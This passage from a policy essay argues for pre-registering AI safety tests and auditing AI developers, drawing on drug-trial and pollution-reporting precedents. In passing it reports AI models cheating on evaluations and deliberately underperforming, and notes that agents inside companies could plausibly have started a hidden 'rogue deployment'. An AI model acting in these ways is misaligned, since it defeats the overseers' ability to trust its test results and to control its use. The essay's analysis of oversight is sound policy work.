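The reporting of antidepressant trials improved less. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell by half. But six of the 15 negative trials remained unpublished, five of them on one drug, vilazodone. The researchers think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of it anyway.

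They also describe enforcement of the 2007 law as lax, with the government yet to collect more than $5 billion in fines that researchers had accrued by missing reporting deadlines.

The contrast between these results suggests that the need for approval had more effect than the threat of a fine, although the trials also differed in other ways. AI regulators would be in the weaker position, because the laws of the EU, California and New York let a developer release a model without a regulator approving its test results. Those laws therefore depend heavily on penalties after the event.

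Reporting was even worse where standards carried no legal duty. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, about 90% of the universities' completed trials that were old enough to need results on the registry had none there. The World Health Organization recommended posting results, but US law required it for only four of the trials.

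A completed form can still omit the main result. According to *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, only half of the completed trials with results on the registry gave either an estimate of the treatment's effect or a measure of statistical significance for their first main outcome. Significant results seemed much less common among trials that gave neither. This supports the sceptics, but the problem is simple to fix, since a registry can reject forms that omit the main result.

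*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the journal article in 74% of the late-stage trials it checked. Some discrepancies may be trivial, and the figure does not show which version was right, but nobody could have found them from the article alone. An AI company's filing and its system card could reveal discrepancies in the same way if somebody compares them.

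### Counting toxic chemicals

Pollution reports offer a test of whether disclosure changes what companies do as well as what they publish. In 1986, after a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress required manufacturers to report how much of each listed chemical every factory released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures each year as the Toxics Release Inventory.

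The reports revealed far more pollution than many people had expected. In 1985 a congressman estimated that companies released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry dismissed the figure as paranoia. The first reports gave a total of 2.7 billion pounds, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), though this included some chemicals that the government later took off the list. A standard form for each factory and chemical also let people compare companies for the first time.

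Reported releases then fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited disclosure. Graham and Miller are more cautious, because new controls on air pollution in 1990 gave companies more reason to cut releases, and a few large factories had a disproportionate effect on the totals when they closed or changed their methods. Bui, who studied petroleum refineries, concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall but was not its only cause. The effects of disclosure and regulation are hard to separate, because the alarming early totals had added to the pressure for the 1990 law.

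Graham and Miller cite *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), which found that half of the reduction in reported toxic waste between 1991 and 1994 came from "paper changes" rather than actual reductions in waste. For example, a factory might reclassify a process from recycling to production, which it did not have to report. The study was a telephone survey by the Hampshire Research Institute, where Miller worked.

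That finding is about waste, most of which factories recycle or treat. Only about 10% of it enters the environment directly, as releases. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, report that the same research attributed over 90% of the reductions in releases to changes in factories' operations and production levels. Paper changes therefore probably explain little of the fall in releases, though a reduction would count as real even if the factory simply made less.

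Measurements from outside the factories give more reason for doubt. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of natural measurements, 1 is the most common first digit, 2 the next most common, and so on. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that factories were not estimating those releases accurately. It does not prove that they lied, since the law let them estimate releases instead of measuring them, and choose their own method.

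The choice of method could change the figures greatly. When the American paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills reported ten times as much methanol emissions as before. METR's three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also produced very different figures. A yearly comparison of AI models would therefore need either the same scoring method every year or, when the method changes, results under both the old and new methods.

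The inventory also counted pounds of chemicals without adjusting for how poisonous they were. Executives wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters, and the quickest way was often a simple fix or a switch to an unlisted chemical. Ranking AI companies by their scores on a few safety tests would similarly tempt them to look for the quickest way to improve their rank.

In the first five years, however, the EPA did carry out over 3,200 inspections and fine 683 facilities for failing to report. A separate enforcement drive in Minnesota found many more companies that had not reported, but most were small polluters, so adding them hardly changed the totals. The EPA also calls the factories with the biggest changes in their reported figures to verify them, according to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*. An AI regulator could likewise ask a developer to verify a score that drops sharply from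 one model to the next.

### What AI rules require so far

The evidence from medicine and pollution supports four practices for AI evaluations. Current AI rules contain parts of each.

| Practice | Closest AI rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Declare tests and decision rules before testing** | STREAM gives credit for criteria registered in advance; the EU code requires criteria for acceptable risk in the framework | A legal duty to file the tests themselves beforehand |
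| **Report every test run** | The EU's Model Report covers the company's risk assessment; California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public summaries | An outside register that would reveal a missing test |
| **Let the regulator hold the raw records** | The European Commission can demand them | Automatic submission, as with drug trials |
| **Penalise silence** | The EU, California and New York can all seek fines | A record of using them |

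Advance declaration is the least developed of the four. Anthropic no longer names its evaluations in advance, and it reworded its CB-2 threshold shortly before reporting on Mythos 5. It says it chose the human scores for the RNA design task beforehand, but readers cannot verify this. A dated plan held by a regulator would have shown whether it did.

### How a company could register its tests

Before testing a model, the company would file a plan listing the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, and the tools and prompting methods it would use. The company would also specify how to score cheating and incomplete answers, and which results would lead to stronger safeguards. For a decision that depends on expert opinion, it could list the questions for the experts and require each to answer separately before they discussed the evidence.

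Anthropic blamed Mythos 5's low virology score on short answers. A plan written in advance could have required testers to ask for full answers and rerun the test if the model skipped steps. Anthropic would then have had a more reliable score and would not have needed to explain why it set the low one aside.

Afterwards the company would account for every test in the plan, including those it abandoned, and send the regulator the transcripts and scores. It could change the plan or add tests when something unexpected happened, as long as it dated and explained each change. Readers could then give less weight to a test the company designed after seeing other results.

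The main loophole is that a company could run tests privately and register only the ones whose results it liked. A drug company would find this difficult, because it has to recruit patients and doctors before it learns anything. An AI company can run a test in an afternoon without any outsider knowing. For registration to work, companies would therefore have to log all evaluation runs automatically, and the regulator would have to check a sample of the logs against the registered plans.

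### Where AI differs from medicine

A drug company has to show that its product does something, while an AI company making a threshold decision usually hopes to show that its model cannot do something. A weak test therefore tends to hurt the drug company but help the AI company. A trial with too few patients will often miss a drug's benefit, and a test with too few people or poor prompting will often miss a dangerous ability.

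An AI company could therefore register a weak test, run it as planned and report a reassuring result. To prevent this, the plan should state the smallest effect that would matter and the test's chance of detecting it. Under this rule, the main result from the trial of novices in a biology laboratory would count as inconclusive. If registration worked for AI, the share of tests that clear a model would probably fall, as the share of heart trials showing a benefit did.

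AI companies also replace their models within months, and sometimes change them within weeks, so the 12 months that American law allows for reporting a trial would be far too long. Companies would have to send the regulator their results before releasing a model. A company could file one plan for a whole series of models and record only what it changes for each. The plan could also specify which changes to a released model, such as further training or access to new tools, would require repeating the tests.

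Publishing an AI task can also make the results less accurate, because the task can end up in a model's training data and the score may then reflect memory instead of ability. A heart trial that announces it will count deaths does not have this problem. To avoid it, an AI company could publish the type of test, the scoring method and the decision rule, and give the tasks privately to the regulator. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the task file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the company retired and released the tasks, anyone could use the code to check that they were the ones it had registered.

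## Whether secrecy, cost and a shortage of assessors limit what can be required

Registering test plans and filing raw results would give outsiders some of a company's most sensitive material. AI companies and some officials object that such requirements would leak secrets, slow useful work and burden smaller developers. Making the industry's case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors should receive only the minimum necessary information, that repeating a company's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do the work well. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will leave the companies largely to themselves, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

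Brundage and colleagues reply that companies in many industries already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. This answers the concern about secrecy well but the shortage of assessors less well, because AI has far fewer trained assessors than the thousands of accountants who carry out financial audits.

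### What a company may reasonably withhold

Companies withhold different kinds of material for different reasons. A rule that treats all confidential material the same way would let them hide evidence they could safely show to someone.

| Material | Risk of sharing it | Possible remedy | What becomes harder to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous details**, such as a working way round a model's safeguards | Attackers could use them | Assessors read them on the company's premises; the company files them confidentially with a government body | The public cannot check the evidence at all |
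| **Trade secrets**, such as training methods | Competitors could copy them | Only the most trusted assessors see them; the parties fix the categories for redaction in advance | Readers cannot follow reasoning that depends on them |
| **Customer data** | Customers lose privacy | The company runs the assessor's search itself and returns totals or anonymised samples | The assessor must trust that the search covered all the records |
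| **Legal advice** | The company may lose the right to keep it out of court | The company withholds the advice, but lists the documents and hands over the underlying facts | The company could label an ordinary safety memo as legal advice |

On-site reading is the most familiar of these remedies. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" often studies the target's secrets in a "clean room", a closed-off physical or digital space, and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI assessors could work the same way on computers that the company monitors. But if the evidence stays with the company and the company changes or deletes it, nobody can check the assessors' work later. A law could solve this by requiring the company to keep a sealed copy of everything the assessors read.

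A company can also divide its secrets among several assessors, so that a leak by one of them does less damage. But if one assessor sees only the security records and another sees only the test results, they may miss a problem that involves both. At least one person should see everything, even if that person works under stricter rules than the rest of the team.

Fixing the redaction categories beforehand stops a company from inventing a reason to remove an unwelcome finding, but it helps much less if the categories are broad. For example, METR studied research at Anthropic on terms that let the company redact any non-public information. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, and that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number. METR also saw no bottleneck that would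 stop progress from accelerating further. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The public therefore has little means of judging METR's conclusion on whether the acceleration will continue.

Assessors should always be free to say that something is missing and how it affects their conclusions, as Apollo Research can under its agreement with OpenAI. Doing so reveals almost no confidential information about the company. Readers can then judge how cautious to be, though they still can't see the missing evidence.

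When an assessment is published with redactions, a regulator or another qualified assessor could read the complete file and say publicly whether the conclusion follows from it. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for summaries, where the auditor would attest that the company's public version is fair and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The public would still have to trust experts, but would no longer have to rely on a single team.

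Even assessors sometimes get a company's statement instead of evidence. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A checklist helps catch misunderstandings about how a model works, but it offers little protection against a company willing to lie unless false answers carry a penalty.

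The best evidence that assessors can handle secrets comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. Publishing these important findings gave away no company's training methods. But the four companies agreed to take part, so the exercise does not show that an assessor could get the same material from a company that objected.

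Assessors also have secrets, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware that let both sides keep their material private. It worked, but only on small systems not in commercial use, so a legislature should not assume that the method is ready for the largest models.

### Who would do the work

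METR, probably the best-known assessor, is much smaller than the companies it studies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in April 2026 as a 30-person organisation. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools donors' money for large projects, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Koivula and Tlaie's estimates for their levy on capital spending imply that each top AI company was spending $20 billion to $100 billion.

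If METR was still about the same size in October, the six people it placed at Anthropic were a fifth of its staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important areas unexamined. He is right if an audit means examining the whole company. Six people can still investigate a few well-chosen questions, as METR did in its earlier, smaller reviews, as long as nobody presents their report as an assessment of the rest of the company.

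New organisations are growing, but not all of them will add assessors. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its work could help create a profession of auditors, but staff working on standards and policy do not increase the number of people who can test a model.

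Governments started with more money and staff, though not all of those staff work on safety testing. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only one of the office's five units covered AI safety. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That sum was several times METR's Audacious grant and helps explain why the institute can run difficult experiments such as its trial of models that deliberately underperform.

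Money alone will not end the shortage of assessors. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. AI companies are hiring from the same small group. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that several prominent economists and philosophers have left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics or philosophy. Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, has joined OpenAI.

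Hashim thinks access may attract these experts even more than pay, since people outside the companies cannot see the most advanced systems. If so, rules that give assessors deep access would also help to recruit them, and a legal right to see unreleased models might help more than a modest rise in salaries.

Brundage and colleagues also propose training university researchers, including graduate students, to do part of the work. This could bring in people quickly, but many may hope to work for an AI company later, and a strict ban on doing so would put them off. They also suggest that recent company employees could do narrow technical tasks while somebody else leads the audit. That seems a sensible compromise while experts are scarce, provided the audit report names these employees and their former employers.

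The companies also cause part of the shortage themselves. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Several groups often share one connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they finish. The Frontier Model Forum is right that qualified assessors are scarce, but its members could let the existing ones get much more done by giving them more time and more capacity.

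### What audits cost and who can afford them

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron scandal, is the closest precedent for the cost of a compulsory audit of internal procedures. Every year, managers of a listed company must assess its controls over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

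The rule had benefits, but it was hard on small companies. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of the size limit that decided who had to comply first. He found that the rule made companies report their earnings more cautiously but, on balance, reduced the market value of the small ones. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that larger companies pay more to comply, but the cost is a greater burden for smaller ones.

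In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the outside audit of their controls. The Government Accountability Office's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies had generally been more likely to correct accounts they had already published. This suggests that the audits prevent some errors but does not prove it, because small companies may have weaker accounting departments anyway.

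For AI audits, the main cost estimates are the rough ones from Brundage and colleagues, which run from $300,000 for the lightest audit to several million dollars a year for the most thorough. Hardly anybody has done the more thorough kinds. Even so, the estimates are small beside the revenues of the companies that the laws and bills cover:

- **Illinois's audit law** applies to companies with revenues above $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them 0.2% of its revenue.
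- **The FRONTIER Act's audit** would reach companies with revenues of just over $50 million, for which the same audit would cost 2%. But such a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so it could probably pay.
- **The FRONTIER Act's continuing review** would apply only above $5 billion in revenue. A $5 million review would cost 0.1%.

The burden on small firms is therefore a good argument for a size threshold, which these laws and bills already have, but not against auditing the largest developers.

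The estimates could still be too low. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked him for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. A test with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran it, about as much as an entire audit of a less thorough kind. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but say auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving.

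Delay could cost a company far more than the auditor's fee. If waiting a month for a review cost a company with $5 billion in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, it would lose $50 million, ten times the price of a $5 million review. Companies' complaints about slower releases are therefore more serious than their complaints about fees, and a good rule would let assessors begin work long before the planned release date.

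### Keeping up with new models

An annual audit is slow by the standards of the AI industry. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the lead on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Anthropic has followed Mythos 5, released in June 2026, with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. An auditor who spent four months on Mythos 5 might report on a system that few people still used.

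One answer is to audit the company instead of each model. The way a company protects its weights, runs its tests and handles disagreement among its staff usually changes more slowly than its products do. Brundage and colleagues think a thorough check of these practices once or twice a year would be enough. If an auditor found, for example, that a company regularly stops testing too early, this would cast doubt on every model the company had cleared. But good procedures can still produce a wrong decision, so the audit could not establish whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed a particular threshold. These practices can also change quickly, as Anthropic's repeated policy revisions in 2026 showed.

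Software that monitors a model continuously between audits could detect a new version, a disabled safety filter or an unexpected shift in behaviour, and warn the auditor that an earlier opinion might no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues also describe one-way connections that would send agreed, limited information out of a data centre without letting anyone send commands in.

Monitoring is better at detecting changes to a system than at showing whether they are dangerous. Companies update their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, a small team will spend its time on harmless updates, and if it is too high, an auditor's approval will remain in force when it is no longer valid. For now, it seems more realistic for the auditor to check only that the model in use is the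 one they examined and that its main safeguards are still switched on.

The third option is to start a review when an important event occurs, such as a very large training run, the first internal use of a new model, a release, a serious incident or an edit to a threshold. This suits threshold decisions best, because the assessors look at the decision while the company can still change it. Under such a rule, Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May 2026 would have triggered an outside review before the company judged Mythos 5 against the new text.

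A review triggered only by a model's release would come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad intentions could already do harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument because it began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A review should therefore start before a company lets a new model use powerful tools internally. The law should also define each event that triggers a review by something an outsider can confirm, such as the amount of computing power used in training, rather than by the company's own finding that a model has become dangerous.

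The three approaches work best together. Auditors who study the organisation every year would already know its staff and records when an urgent decision came up, so they could spend more of their time on the doubtful cases. The Frontier Model Forum says that checking selected results may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models close to one may also benefit from independent testing.

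If a law covered five developers, auditing them and carrying out urgent reviews would take roughly 21 people working full time. This assumes that eight people spend four months a year auditing each company, and that four people spend 20 working days on each of four urgent reviews per company. Such a team is plausible, although it would need specialists in biology and cybersecurity who are hard to find, and METR had only about 30 staff in April. Giving 50 companies the same treatment would take more than 200 people. A legislature that wants thorough reviews soon should therefore start with the few largest developers and extend the duty to others as more assessors become available.
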